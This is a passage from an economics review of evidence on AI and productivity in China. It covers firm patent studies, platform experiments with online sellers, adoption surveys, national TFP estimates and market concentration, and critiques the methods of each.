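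Companies with more AI patents also ask for more skills when they hire. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, analysed 14 million job advertisements by listed companies and their subsidiaries from 2018 to 2022. They trained a language model to match each sentence to a European list of 13,939 skills, including skills that were implied but not named. Companies with more AI patents listed more of the standard skills for an occupation and more skills beyond those. Some of these extra skills entered the occupation's official description only in 2022, after the companies had asked for them. Their advertisements also used fewer vague phrases such as "some knowledge of".

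Chen, Sun and Yuan tested for causation using differences in how often patent examiners approve applications. Applications go to examiners through a queue, so two companies with equally good applications can end up with different numbers of patents by luck. This instrument is more credible than most in studies of listed firms, because a company can hardly choose its examiner.

However, the company has made its invention whether or not the examiner approves the patent. The comparison therefore captures the effect of winning a patent, which can bring exclusive rights, prestige and, in these years, a local subsidy. It doesn't isolate the effect of using AI. Job advertisements show the skills employers ask for, which may differ from those of the people they hire.

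### Does AI raise or lower labour's share?

Labour's share is the part of a firm's income that goes to its workers. AI could lower it by replacing staff, or raise it by leading firms to hire more engineers. Three studies of listed firms all measure it as cash paid to and for employees divided by revenue, but their results differ on whether AI raises or lowers it. One of them, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Technology Influence Labor Share* (2025), also uses AI patents.

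| Study | Company-years and period | AI measure | Firm effects | Change in labour's share per unit of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 34,105, 2008–2022, no financial companies | ln(AI words + 1) | Yes | +0.23 points |
| *How Does Artificial Intelligence Technology Influence Labor Share* | 31,467, 2012–2022 | Logarithm of AI patents granted | No | Positive |
| *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Skill Premium* | 17,825, 2012–2022, no finance, software or research companies | ln(AI patent applications + 1) | Yes | −2.2 points |

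Zhu and colleagues' regression doesn't support their main claim, that a rise of 10 percentage points in AI intensity goes with a rise of 2.3 points in labour's share, which averages 13.2% in their sample. They multiplied the coefficient of 0.0023 by ten, but their measure is logarithmic, so this corresponds to a rise of ten log units, and no company in the sample scores above 4.6. Ten per cent more AI words is associated with a rise of only about 0.02 points in labour's share, and an increase of one standard deviation in the measure with a rise of 0.28 points. The negative estimate is larger, with a first AI patent associated with a fall of about 1.5 points.

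The choice between counting words and counting patents doesn't explain the disagreement, because Zhu and colleagues also measured AI by patents and found an increase of 0.25 points per unit. Leaving out software companies doesn't explain it either, because their main estimate fell to 0.16 points but was still positive.

The control variables may matter more. Suppose AI raises the casting factory's revenue from 100 million to 110 million yuan while its wage bill stays at 20 million. Labour's share falls from 20% to 18.2%. The factory's assets also shrink relative to its revenue, and both studies that find an increase control for assets relative to revenue. Their regressions would therefore attribute part of the fall in labour's share to that control instead of to AI. The study that finds a decrease has no such control. Running each regression with the other studies' controls would show how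 much the choice of controls affects the results.

The studies also disagree about fixed assets per worker. Zhu and colleagues find that they fall by about 2% for each unit of AI, while the study with the negative result finds that they rise. Until someone reconciles these results on the same companies, it remains unclear whether AI has raised or lowered labour's share. Even a clear rise would not necessarily mean that workers are better off, because labour's share also goes up when revenue falls and pay stays the same.

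### Why mediation tests do not establish a channel

Many of these studies go on to say *how* AI has its effect, for example by changing the mix of skills. They usually rely on a mediation test, which Baron and Kenny described in 1986. It has two steps after the main regression:

1. channel = a × AI + other factors
2. outcome = b × channel + c × AI + other factors

If a and b are both significant, the researchers conclude that AI works partly through the channel, and they estimate the size of that part as a × b. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Skill Premium*, for instance, TFP is 0.123 higher for each additional unit of AI (a), and the pay gap is 0.208 higher for each additional unit of TFP (b). Their product is 0.026, or 36% of the total effect of 0.072.

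The test can indicate a channel where none exists. Suppose that 1,000 foundries have appointed an ambitious new director and another 1,000 have not. The new directors renegotiate contracts, which raises productivity by 10%. They also like modern methods, so 80% of their foundries buy AI and 80% hire engineers, while in the other group 20% buy AI and 20% hire engineers. Within each group, foundries with AI are no more likely to hire engineers than those without it. Neither the AI nor the engineers affect productivity.

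A researcher who cannot see the directors will find the following:

- **Main regression:** foundries with AI are 6 points more productive, because 80% of them have a new director, compared with 20% of the rest.
- **Step one:** 68% of the foundries with AI have hired engineers, compared with 32% of the others, so a is 0.36.
- **Step two:** comparing foundries with the same AI status, those with new engineers are 4.4 points more productive, so b is 4.4.

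The estimated contribution of hiring engineers is therefore 0.36 × 4.4, or about 1.6 of the 6 points. The researcher would report that a quarter of AI's effect on productivity comes from hiring engineers, even though neither AI nor hiring engineers has any effect on productivity.

Standard remedies don't solve this. Many researchers add a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data to see how much a × b varies. With 2,000 foundries, it would give a narrow range around 1.6 points despite the bias, because it measures only chance variation. Firm effects don't remove the bias either, because the directors arrived during the study period.

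*How Does Artificial Intelligence Technology Influence Labor Share* uses a weaker version of the test, which leaves AI out of the second step. It shows that companies with more AI patents have more graduates, technicians and R&D staff, and that companies with more of these workers have a higher labour share. The second finding would be unsurprising even without AI, because skilled workers earn more.

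The study of the skill premium tests four channels one at a time (less routine work, higher productivity, more capital per worker and more R&D), adds up the results and concludes that they explain 73.5% of AI's effect. But R&D and new equipment can raise productivity, so the total may count the same effect more than once.

A lottery that decided which foundries got AI would make only the first step reliable, the estimate of whether AI leads foundries to hire engineers. Ambitious directors would still hire more engineers, so the second step would still attribute the directors' contracts to the engineers. Researchers would also need something unrelated to management that changed hiring, such as a second lottery for subsidised engineers.

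## Platform records and field experiments with small online sellers in China

When a shop with five employees uses AI to write its product listings, the online shopping platform can see this in its logs, because the shop runs its business in the platform's software. The logs record each request to the AI, alongside the shop's listings, orders and monthly sales. This use does not show up in patents, job advertisements or annual reports.

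Platforms also change who pays for AI. A platform builds the models once, using data from all its sellers, and supplies finished tools, so a seller needs no engineers or data of its own. In February 2025 Alibaba's wholesale platform, 1688, announced that its AI tools for merchants would be free, according to China Daily's *E-commerce firms rush to leverage smart tech*. Platforms publish flattering figures about such tools. Alibaba's *AI Powers Large-scale Applications at the World’s Largest Shopping Festival*, for example, attributes a 12% higher return on marketing to an AI system that bids for advertising space. Academic studies with comparison groups are better evidence, although they also depend on a platform's cooperation.

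### Sellers who adopted a platform's AI

*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest record of small firms using AI. It uses data from October 2023 to July 2025 from a leading Chinese e-commerce platform, which began testing AI in its sellers' software in March 2024. In April 2024 the platform launched tools that create and edit product titles, images and videos. In July it added tools for running the business, which produce daily performance reports, compare a seller with its competitors, suggest products and suppliers, and help with promotions and customer service. Sellers get one month free and then pay 99 yuan a month.

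The main estimates are for sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, less than 0.3% of the median A-share company's revenue. Adopting the AI raised their monthly sales by 51.6% and the number of orders by 47.0%, so the average order value rose by only about 3%. Adopters reached more customers, updated their product lines faster and offered better products and service. The smallest sellers had the largest percentage gains.

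Theory could not have predicted which sellers would gain most. Barwick and colleagues point out that a standard tool partly duplicates skills that capable sellers already have, which favours weaker sellers, but that capable sellers may also be better at choosing which suggestions to follow. In a trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs, an AI business assistant helped strong performers and hurt weak ones.

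The estimates come from a matched difference-in-differences, which compares each adopter with non-adopters that looked similar beforehand. Matching can only use what the platform records, which doesn't include a seller's plans. For example, a seller who has just found a cheap supplier has many new listings to write and so a good reason to pay for AI, but her sales would have grown even without it.

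Barwick and colleagues report that instrumental-variable estimates confirm their results. For instance, if a platform happened to advertise its AI more to some sellers than to others, that difference could serve as an instrument, provided the platform didn't also help those sellers in other ways.

The sheer size of the estimate is a reason for caution. A seller with annual sales of 1 million yuan would gain about 43,000 yuan in sales a month. At an assumed profit of 10% on the extra sales, that is 4,300 yuan a month for a fee of 99 yuan. Few sellers who expected such a return would turn it down. Those who didn't adopt may not have known about it, or they may have had less to gain, in which case the 51.6% says little about what AI would do for them. Some of it may also be growth that adopters would have had without AI. (At the same 10%, a seller with monthly sales below about 1,900 yuan would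 not earn back the fee.)

The platform also decides which products shoppers see. Adopters will move up the search results if the platform ranks fresh listings with many pictures higher, or if it favours subscribers regardless of their listings. In both cases, a comparison of adopters with non-adopters counts the extra traffic as an effect of AI.

### Cheaper routine work and better information

Barwick and colleagues give two explanations for the gains. One is that AI makes routine work cheaper. Adopters produced more product content and changed their listings more often, yet spent less staff time per order. The gains were largest for sellers whose costs had been highest relative to their sales.

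The other is that AI improves information on both sides of the sale. Shoppers cannot examine the goods in person, and sellers have to guess what shoppers will want. Adopters posted fuller product information, and they gained most in markets where demand was hard to predict and shoppers often ended up with unsuitable products. This was especially true of small sellers.

These patterns are more informative than a standard mediation test, because a seller who was going to grow anyway had no obvious reason to grow faster in those markets. But they are not conclusive, because more sellers have sudden runs of success where demand is hard to predict, and a seller may well sign up for AI during one.

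Data from the whole marketplace may matter as much as generated text and pictures. *The Role of Digital Platforms in Data Markets* examines a natural experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's main marketplace, in which retailers gained access to advanced data analysis. This access raised their sales by 31.8% beyond the effect of descriptive tools, which summarise what has already happened. Tools that used data from across the platform had larger and more lasting effects than tools that used only the retailer's own data, and small retailers benefited most. Retailers sold in 6.8% more product categories and introduced 10.5% more new items, but did not change their prices or advertising budgets.

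Retailers still chose whether to use these tools, so selection could inflate this estimate too. To reduce this bias, *The Role of Digital Platforms in Data Markets* uses synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights non-adopters so that their combined sales follow the same path as adopters' sales before adoption. If the result is right, a seller who subscribes to a general chatbot may gain much less than one who uses a platform's AI, because the chatbot has no information about what other shops are selling.

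### Whether adopters took sales from other sellers

An adopter's gain can come at a competitor's expense. Suppose two sellers each get 100 orders a month. After one adopts AI, it gets 130 orders and the other gets 85. The adopter now has 53% more orders than its competitor, but total orders have risen by only 7.5%.

Barwick and colleagues therefore also looked at whole product categories, where sales that move between sellers cancel out. Categories in which information had been poor before the AI arrived later had higher sales by existing firms, more new firms and more new products. They conclude that AI enlarged these markets and did not just redistribute sales.

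That is good evidence against pure redistribution within a category. But the comparison shows only that some categories grew more than others, so it doesn't establish how much of the 51.6% was new business. Shoppers might have spent less in the other categories or on competing platforms. The platform may also have promoted the growing categories for other reasons.

### Experiments that randomised shoppers

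Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when sellers choose whether to adopt AI. In *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report seven randomised experiments that an unnamed cross-border platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. The platform connects mostly small sellers with shoppers in more than 100 countries. In six experiments it randomly assigned shoppers to a version of its service with or without generative AI, and in the seventh it randomly assigned products.

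| AI tool | Tested on | What the comparison group got | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | 44,614 shoppers | A notice that no service was available | Sales +16.3% |
| Search translation that interprets the query | 1.8 million shoppers | Basic translation | Sales +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | 4.8 million shoppers | Existing descriptions, if any | Sales +2.1% |
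| Marketing messages on phones | 13.7 million shoppers | Messages written by staff | Sales +1.6%, not significant |
| Titles for Google advertisements | 1.2 million products | Sellers' own titles | Sales −4.5%, not significant |
| Defence against payment disputes | About 30,000 shoppers | Human agents | Success rate +15% |
| Live chat translation | About 200,000 shoppers | Filipino agents without AI translation | Satisfaction +5.2% |

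The last two figures come from the platform's own analysts, who did not report whether they were statistically significant.

The size of each effect depended heavily on what the AI replaced. Sales were 16.3% higher with the chatbot than with no service. In a separate comparison with human agents, sales were 3.7% higher with the chatbot, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6% to +14%. These figures imply that human agents alone raised sales by about 12% over no service, so much of the chatbot's effect comes from answering shoppers' questions. When the chatbot passed unresolved questions to human agents, sales were 11.5% higher than with human agents alone, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

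The same was true of product descriptions. AI raised sales of English-language listings by 6.5% when the original description had fewer than 50 words, but had no significant effect when it was longer. The platform tested the search tool in Arabic, Japanese and Polish, which its older translation system had handled badly, so shoppers who search in English would probably benefit less.

AI did worst at writing advertisements. Google showed ads with AI-written titles less often, and shoppers clicked on them less. Fang and colleagues suggest that the model, which had not been adapted to online retail, left out phrases that attract buyers. In one title for sunglasses, it dropped "New Arrival".

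The data on returns and reviews give little sign that AI raised sales by misleading shoppers. Return rates fell by 3.9% with the AI descriptions and by 11.4% with the marketing messages. They did not rise significantly with the other tools for which the platform had data.

Fang and colleagues add up the four tools with positive estimates and put the gain at $4.63 to $5.18 per shopper a year. This is probably too high for an average shopper. About half of it comes from the search tool, where they assume that every shopper would gain as much as those using the three badly served languages. They also assume that every shopper asks the chatbot a question once every two months, although the experiment included only people who had asked one.

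### Why the experiments show smaller gains

The gains in these experiments are far below 51.6%, even for tools that resemble the ones Barwick and colleagues studied. Part of the gap arises because a seller who adopts the whole system can use it for many tasks over several months and to launch new products, while the experiments tested one tool at a time for between a day and two months.

The two designs also measure different things. Most of the experiments measured a shopper's total spending in the part of the service being tested, so an order that moved from one seller to another there did not count as a gain. The platform also could not have produced the result by favouring sellers who adopted AI, because both groups of shoppers were buying from the same sellers. Barwick and colleagues' estimate for individual sellers may include orders taken from other sellers and favouring by the platform,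 as well as the growth of sellers who adopted AI because they were already expanding. How much each contributes is unknown.

The experiments also provide only weak evidence that small firms gain more. The first version of Fang and colleagues' paper reported disproportionately large gains for smaller and newer sellers, but a later version, retitled *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, describes most differences between sellers as statistically insignificant. There is clearer evidence of differences between shoppers. Those who had previously bought little on the platform responded more to the AI tools than regular customers did.

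### Faster service without fewer problems

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured work directly, in an experiment with 5,940 customer-service agents on Taobao in January and February 2024. The agents all had less than a year's experience, worked for the platform and handled matters such as refunds and late deliveries. Alibaba, which employs two of the paper's six authors, gave 2,895 randomly chosen agents an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

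Access to the assistant shortened the average chat by 1.1%, or about 5 seconds out of nearly 8 minutes. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But the AI did not solve more problems, which speed and ratings alone would not have shown. Customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats.

Agents used the suggestions in only about a quarter of their chats, so the effect of using the assistant is larger than the effect of having access to it. Ni and colleagues estimated the effect of use by treating the lottery as an instrument, and found that an agent who went from never using the suggestions to using them in every chat would finish about 4% faster.

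The assistant helped weaker agents most and made the best ones worse. Agents who had been in the top fifth by customer rating received lower ratings after getting access, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Agents typically handle two or three chats at once, and the best ones left customers waiting longer when they used AI because they were dealing with other chats. Since everyone in the experiment was fairly new, the result may not apply to agents with years of experience.

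### From sales to productivity

Even a perfectly measured rise in sales is not a rise in TFP, because a shop that sells more has to buy more stock. Suppose that goods for resale have a weight of 0.8, labour 0.15 and capital 0.05. A seller's sales and purchases of goods both rise by 51.6%, while its capital stays the same. Its orders rise by 47%, and staff time per order falls by a tenth, so total staff time rises by 32%. For changes this large, the calculation needs logarithms:

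TFP growth = 0.416 − (0.8 × 0.416) − (0.15 × 0.280) − (0.05 × 0) = 0.041

TFP therefore rises by only about 4%, and sales per hour of work by about 15%. The weights and the fall in staff time are invented, but any shop that spends most of its revenue on stock will show a similar gap between sales growth and TFP growth.

Randomisation doesn't solve this problem. Extra sales need extra goods, but the first version of Fang and colleagues' paper equated the sales gains with TFP gains of about the same size, on the grounds that labour, capital and prices were the same in both groups. With the weights above, and no change in labour or capital, the chatbot's 16.3% sales gain would be a TFP gain of about 3%. The later version treats the results as gains in sales and acknowledges that they leave out the cost of developing and running the AI. That cost may be considerable, since daily requests to the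 platform's AI tools rose from about 50 million in mid-2024 to more than a billion in mid-2025.

Experiments that randomize shoppers within one platform also can't show what happens once every platform has similar tools. If a chatbot wins customers from a competing website, the advantage will shrink when the competitor installs one too. Fang and colleagues found no significant change in what shoppers bought elsewhere on the same platform, but they had no data on purchases from competitors. The platform also chose which seven tools to test, partly by how much it expected them to raise sales, so their average effect is probably higher than that of AI in retail generally, and results in factories or hospitals could be quite different.

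Randomly giving some sellers access to AI would test its effect on small firms more directly, and platforms can do this. *Lifting Growth Barriers for New Firms* (Jin and Sun, 2020) reports a randomized experiment with business training that covered over two million new sellers on a large e-commerce platform. Sellers with access to the training earned higher revenue. A platform could offer its AI to a random half of new sellers in the same way. To measure productivity, it would also need data on what those sellers spend on stock and wages, and much of that spending happens outside its software.

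## Surveys of adoption and national productivity figures in China

Even if AI raises sales at thousands of small online shops, it may barely change China's overall productivity. The national effect depends on how many firms use AI, how deeply they use it, and whether they gain by taking business from other firms. Surveys from 2026 put the share of firms using AI between about 10% and 95%, largely because they cover different firms and use different questions.

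### Official figures cover larger manufacturers

The main official figures on AI use cover only manufacturers with annual turnover of at least 20 million yuan. In March 2026 the industry minister said that more than 30% of them had adopted AI by the end of 2025 (China Daily, 2026). A state research centre for industrial information security put AI use in "key scenarios" at 34.2% for the first half of 2026, up 5.5 percentage points from the previous year (新华社, *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*, 2026). In October the National Bureau of Statistics gave a similar figure, more than one third (第一财经, *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过1/3*, 2026).

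None of these announcements defines a key scenario, so a factory with one AI camera on one production line could presumably count as much as one that uses AI throughout. The research centre also reports that only 10.6% of these manufacturers use large AI models to change how they do business. Ordinary digital tools are far more common, as 69.5% of firms have digitalised production and 81.4% have digitalised management.

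The turnover threshold excludes most Chinese firms. A manufacturer with the hypothetical casting factory's revenue of 500,000 yuan per worker would need 40 workers to reach it, but the average industrial enterprise has about 27. Services are also excluded entirely.

A survey of randomly chosen firms could fill these gaps. In 2024, the World Bank set out to interview managers or owners at 2,160 randomly selected private firms in China, with PwC's Beijing office doing the fieldwork. But a search found no published figure on AI use from this survey, and no comparison of AI use at small and large firms across the economy.

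### How the question changes the answer

The recruitment company 51job found that nearly 95% of firms had introduced AI (索, 2026, *2026企业AI应用调查显示：近95%已引入，业务流程成深度应用“分水岭”*). Its competitor Zhaopin ran two surveys with Peking University and other institutions, one on individual professionals and one on employment relations. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) summarises both. The table compares their results with the state research centre's.

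| Respondents | What counted as use | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals (Zhaopin and others) | Using an AI tool at least once a week | 97.5% |
| Professionals (Zhaopin and others) | Using an AI tool every day | 47.8% |
| Firms (51job) | Having introduced AI | Nearly 95% |
| Firms (Zhaopin and Peking University) | Using "digital employees" to some degree | 59.7% |
| Firms (Zhaopin and Peking University) | Counting digital employees in the formal headcount, with performance targets | 13.4% |
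| Larger manufacturers (state research centre) | Using AI in key scenarios | 34.2% |
| Larger manufacturers (state research centre) | Using large models to change the business | 10.6% |

The estimates differ partly because the surveys reached different respondents. A recruitment company's clients are firms that hire, probably often for office jobs, where a chatbot is immediately useful. The reported rate also depends on how the question defines adoption, even when the respondents are the same. Deloitte China and HKU's *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) asked more than 100 senior executives in mainland China and Hong Kong how far their company had got with AI. About 92% had at least begun experiments and 64% had moved beyond them, but only 23% had built AI into regular operations and 4% said it had transformed the business.

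AI use also varies across functions within a company. In the same survey, 58% of executives reported using AI in customer service and 45% in operations, but only 28% in finance and 20% in purchasing. Drafting emails with a chatbot and reorganising a factory's inspection around AI both count as adoption, although only the second is likely to measurably affect the company's productivity.

Survey results differed just as much two years earlier. In July 2024 SAS, a company that sells data analysis and AI tools, found that over 80% of Chinese business leaders were using generative AI in their operations (Gordon, 2024, *Over 80% of China's businesses already use generative AI*). A month earlier, an industry report had put adoption among Chinese enterprises at 15% (Yan, 2024, *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023*). Gordon's headline about "China's businesses" overstates the SAS result,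 because SAS surveyed business leaders.

The market research company IDC estimated that the share of industrial firms using AI and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. The 2025 figure gained authority when China's planning agency cited it in a briefing that August and the agency that publishes China's internet statistics reprinted it. China Innovation Watch, which points out this repetition, questions so large a jump. The 47.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the minister's figure of just over 30% for larger manufacturers at the end of 2025, because smaller firms usually adopt later. A change in IDC's definition or sample may explain much of the increase.

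### What managers say they gain

In a September 2026 survey of 205 executives by Deloitte China and the University of Hong Kong (HKU), 49% reported returns from AI below their expectations, according to Yicai's *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026). The earlier edition of the survey found 45%, but with samples this small, the difference could easily be chance.

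A return below expectations isn't necessarily a loss. Executives in the September survey mostly expected returns of 10–25% and more often got less than 10%, so a project that earned 8% could count as a disappointment. The earlier edition gives more detail:

| Return on investment | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Below zero | 0% | 9% |
| Below 10% (but not negative) | 34% | 34% |
| 10% or more | 36% | 22% |
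| Not relevant | 30% | 36% |

About one in seven projects lost money, excluding those for which executives considered returns irrelevant. These figures are partly guesswork, since 60% of companies in the September survey had no systematic way to measure the value of AI.

Using a stricter standard, the consulting company Accenture reported in July 2025 that 9% of 163 Chinese firms in seven industries were getting significant value from AI (Zhang 2025, *Fewer Than One in 10 Chinese Firms Translate AI Adoption Into Productivity*). A year later the figure was 14% of 160 firms in eight industries. The standard required production efficiency to rise by more than 10%, or revenue or profit by more than 5% (Zhang 2026, *As Chinese Firms Crank Up AI Adoption ROI Remains Elusive*).

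This definition makes Accenture's result compatible with the regressions on listed firms. If AI raised revenue and efficiency by 4% and profit by no more than 5% at every firm in the sample, Accenture would report that no firm had achieved significant value. The increase from 9% to 14% is only about 1.4 times its standard error if the two groups are treated as separate random samples.

The Deloitte-HKU and Accenture surveys probably didn't use random samples. Deloitte and HKU describe their respondents but not how they recruited them, and Yicai, in its reports on the Accenture surveys, doesn't explain how Accenture chose its firms. In the first Deloitte-HKU survey, 44% of respondents came from firms with more than 5,000 employees and 37% from firms with 1,000 to 5,000. The results therefore describe large companies whose executives were willing to discuss AI.

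Both sponsors sell advice on adopting AI. High adoption with poor returns is a convenient finding for a consultancy because it suggests that clients need help. Deloitte blames organisation more than technology, and Deloitte China and HKU rank isolated departments (33%) as the main reason AI underperforms, ahead of a lack of quick results (32%) and poor data (31%). The survey had just over 100 respondents, so the gap between the first and third reasons is about two people.

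Evidence from individual companies gives the organisational explanation some support. Zhang reports in *Chinese Firms Embrace AI But Find Adoption Bottleneck Is More Organizational* that Accenture and the appliance maker Haier timed one factory's work from receiving an order to shipping the product. It took 7.1 days, of which production took 2.3 and approvals took most of the rest. If AI halved production time and nothing else changed, the order would ship only 16% sooner.

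Gains also seem to be concentrated in a minority of companies. PwC (2026), which sells AI consulting, surveyed 1,217 companies worldwide and attributed 74% of the economic gains from AI to 20% of them. The average gain can therefore be high even if most adopters gain little.

Companies keep spending on AI even when its results disappoint them. *Most Chinese Firms Are Willing to Hike AI Investment, Accenture Survey Says* (Yicai, 2026) reports that about 57% of firms in a survey of 200 executives planned to fund AI from new budgets. These plans don't show that AI is profitable. *德勤白皮书：企业AI规模化应用存在哪些挑战* (宋, 2026) reports on a Deloitte white paper, which finds that executives now consider not investing riskier than seeing no short-term return.

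### National productivity slowed before generative AI

Most studies of listed firms find that AI was associated with higher TFP in the 2010s, yet national TFP growth slowed in that decade. Capital Economics' *China's push for innovation is not lifting productivity* compares the main estimates. The International Monetary Fund, which uses China's official GDP figures, estimates that TFP growth fell from 3.7% a year in the 2000s to 1.9% in 2010–2019. The Penn World Table, an international database that assumes lower GDP growth, suggests that the level of TFP may even have fallen.

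Using firm records, the IMF economists Cerdeiro and Ruane found that TFP growth had also stalled in manufacturing since 2012, so a property boom was not hiding gains in factories. Their data end in 2019, and none of the national estimates that Capital Economics compares extends into the 2020s, so this evidence can't show whether generative AI has helped.

Even up-to-date estimates might miss a modest effect from AI, because the IMF and Penn World Table figures for the same decade differ by roughly two percentage points a year. If AI added 0.3 points, the choice of GDP series would change the estimate by far more than that.

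### Forecasts that count spending on AI

In some forecasts, AI accounts for a visible share of China's growth, but these forecasts mostly count the production of AI equipment and services. In Yicai's *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China's GDP Growth* (2026), Lu Zhe, chief economist at the broker Soochow Securities, estimates that AI adds 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points to GDP growth in 2025 and 2026. The lower figure comes from adding up AI-related investment and allowing for AI-related imports, and the higher one from input-output tables, which trace how demand for AI products spreads to their suppliers.

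Neither calculation measures how much more the users of AI produce. If a company buys Chinese-made servers for 1 million yuan and never uses them, GDP still rises by up to 1 million yuan that year. National TFP doesn't improve, and it falls later because the country has more capital but no extra output from it.

Lu Zhe also cites a forecast by unnamed institutions that AI could raise China's potential growth rate by 3.5 percentage points by 2035. That would be an enormous increase in annual growth. If the forecast instead means that GDP would be 3.5% higher by 2035, the gain is about 0.4% a year, which is much more plausible.

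### From a firm's gain to a national gain

A simple calculation shows how large an effect to expect. Suppose the firms that adopt AI produce 30% of the country's value added, meaning revenue minus purchased materials and services. Over ten years AI raises their value added by 10% with the same workers and equipment, and other firms don't change:

national gain over ten years = 0.30 × 10% = 3%

gain per year = 1.03^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.3%

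This gain would offset about a sixth of the slowdown in the IMF's estimates. If adopters produced only 10% of value added, the gain would be 0.1% a year.

The 10% isn't directly comparable with the TFP gains in most studies of listed firms, because those studies measure output before subtracting materials. Suppose the casting factory makes goods worth 100 million yuan from materials worth 70 million, so its value added is 30 million. If AI lets it produce 3% more from the same inputs, its value added rises by 3 million, or 10%. The 3–5% gains in some regressions would therefore matter for national productivity if AI caused them and enough firms achieved them.

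Many Chinese firms lack the structured data and standardised work needed to use cloud computing successfully, according to ChinaTalk's *The Political Economy of China's Cloud*. For this reason, and because labour is cheap, many firms use the cloud only for basic jobs such as hosting a website. AI appears to be following a similar path, given the gap between the 95% of firms that have introduced it and the 10.6% of larger manufacturers that use large models to change their business.

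Suppose half of the adopters' extra value added in the calculation above comes from sales taken from rivals, which keep their workers and equipment. Adopters gain 10% and the other firms lose about 2%. A regression comparing the two groups would estimate a gain of about 12%, but national output would rise by only 1.5% over the decade, or 0.15% a year.

Misallocated capital can lower national TFP even if no firm becomes less productive. Suppose each additional yuan of capital would raise annual value added by 0.30 yuan at one foundry and 0.10 yuan at another. If a bank lends 100 million yuan to the second instead of the first, the country loses 20 million yuan of value added a year, although both foundries are as efficient as before.

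China may be misdirecting subsidies on a large scale. Capital Economics cites a 2024 review, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which found that Chinese subsidies tend to go to less productive firms and leave unsubsidised competitors worse off. China's share of world shipbuilding grew from about 10% to half, but by one estimate Capital Economics cites, the subsidies cost five times all the profits the shipyards are likely to make this century.

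The productivity gains from AI may not have arrived yet, but American evidence fits this explanation only in part. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, which covers 2016 to 2025, profitability fell and then rose as companies moved from no AI to deep adoption, but productivity showed no difference. Only 11% of these very large companies had AI deeply integrated into their processes in 2025, and two-thirds of that group were in the technology sector.

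A lag can explain why a new technology hasn't raised productivity growth, but as Capital Economics argues, it doesn't explain why China's growth rate fell. Something else must have pushed it down, though AI may have raised it slightly at the same time.

Firms that raise their prices look more productive in their accounts, but national statisticians adjust for price changes, so these apparent gains don't appear in the national figures. Real gains can also be missing if a product improves in ways that the price index doesn't capture.

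### Cloud computing spread the market out, while AI concentrated it

Whether AI favours large firms affects who gains from it and how much competition they face. In *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, first released in 2024, Lu, Phillips and Yang (2025) compare AI with cloud computing in China. They expected cloud computing to favour small firms and AI to favour large ones. Cloud computing lets small firms rent computing resources they once had to buy, while AI, as firms then used it, required data and specialists that large firms could more easily afford.

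Lu and colleagues based their test on a fall in the price of cloud computing. In 2013 Amazon, Microsoft and IBM announced cloud services in China through local partners, several Chinese providers started up, and a price war followed. The researchers compared 89 industries before and after these changes, according to how exposed each had been to cloud computing and AI in 2012. They measured exposure by the share of firms in each industry whose registered business description contained words such as "web" and "software" for cloud computing, or "machine learning" and "automation" for AI.

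They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. With four equal firms, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one firm grows to 40% of the market and the others shrink to 20% each, the index rises 12% to 0.28.

The table shows the change after 2013 in industries whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, relative to the average before 2013. The concentration figures are from tax survey data for 2007 to 2016, and the exit figures are from registration records for 2007 to 2018.

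| Outcome | Cloud computing | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration, measured by assets | −22% to −35% | +11% to +19% |
| Concentration, measured by sales | −19% to −28% | +10% to +14% |
| Chance of closing, small firms | +18% | +1% |
| Chance of closing, medium-sized firms | +14% | −5% |
| Chance of closing, large firms | +12% | −22% |

Industries more exposed to cloud computing also gained 13–25% more new firms, while exposure to AI made no clear difference. A separate analysis of A-share companies from 2007 to 2023 supports the fixed-cost explanation. Companies had fewer fixed assets relative to revenue when they used cloud computing, and more when they used AI.

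The AI result is less secure than the cloud result. Industries with high AI exposure but little cloud exposure were mostly in manufacturing, so anything that helped large manufacturers after 2013 could look like an effect of AI. One candidate is Made in China 2025, which began in the middle of the period. The keywords also include "automation", and few firms in 2012 were using anything like today's AI.

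Another finding in the paper seems to conflict with the rise in concentration. The index depends only on the number of firms and on how unequal they are in size:

concentration = (1 + CV²) ÷ number of firms

The CV is the standard deviation of firm size divided by the average. Lu and colleagues find that AI didn't significantly change the CV, and that it reduced closures without reducing entry. These results would make concentration fall. However, their average CV is only 0.37, which would mean most firms in an industry were similar in size. They may have calculated it from logarithms, which would hide the growth of a few very large firms. The tax survey covers only about 500,000 firms a year, so the number of firms in it may not follow the number in the registration records.

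Greater concentration can raise national productivity if AI makes the best firms better and they win customers from inefficient ones, because output per worker then rises across the industry. But if AI mainly helps large firms survive, for example because investors fund them more readily, it can keep capital in firms that would otherwise have closed. In Lu and colleagues' data, AI exposure made equity funding more likely only for large firms.

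The effect may also change as AI spreads. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) model firms that pay a fixed cost to use AI, and find that market concentration rises at some stages of adoption and falls at others. A shop that rents a platform's AI for 99 yuan a month faces almost no fixed cost, so the effect of today's AI tools on small firms may be closer to that of cloud computing than to that of AI after 2013.

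## Surveys and natural experiments in other emerging markets

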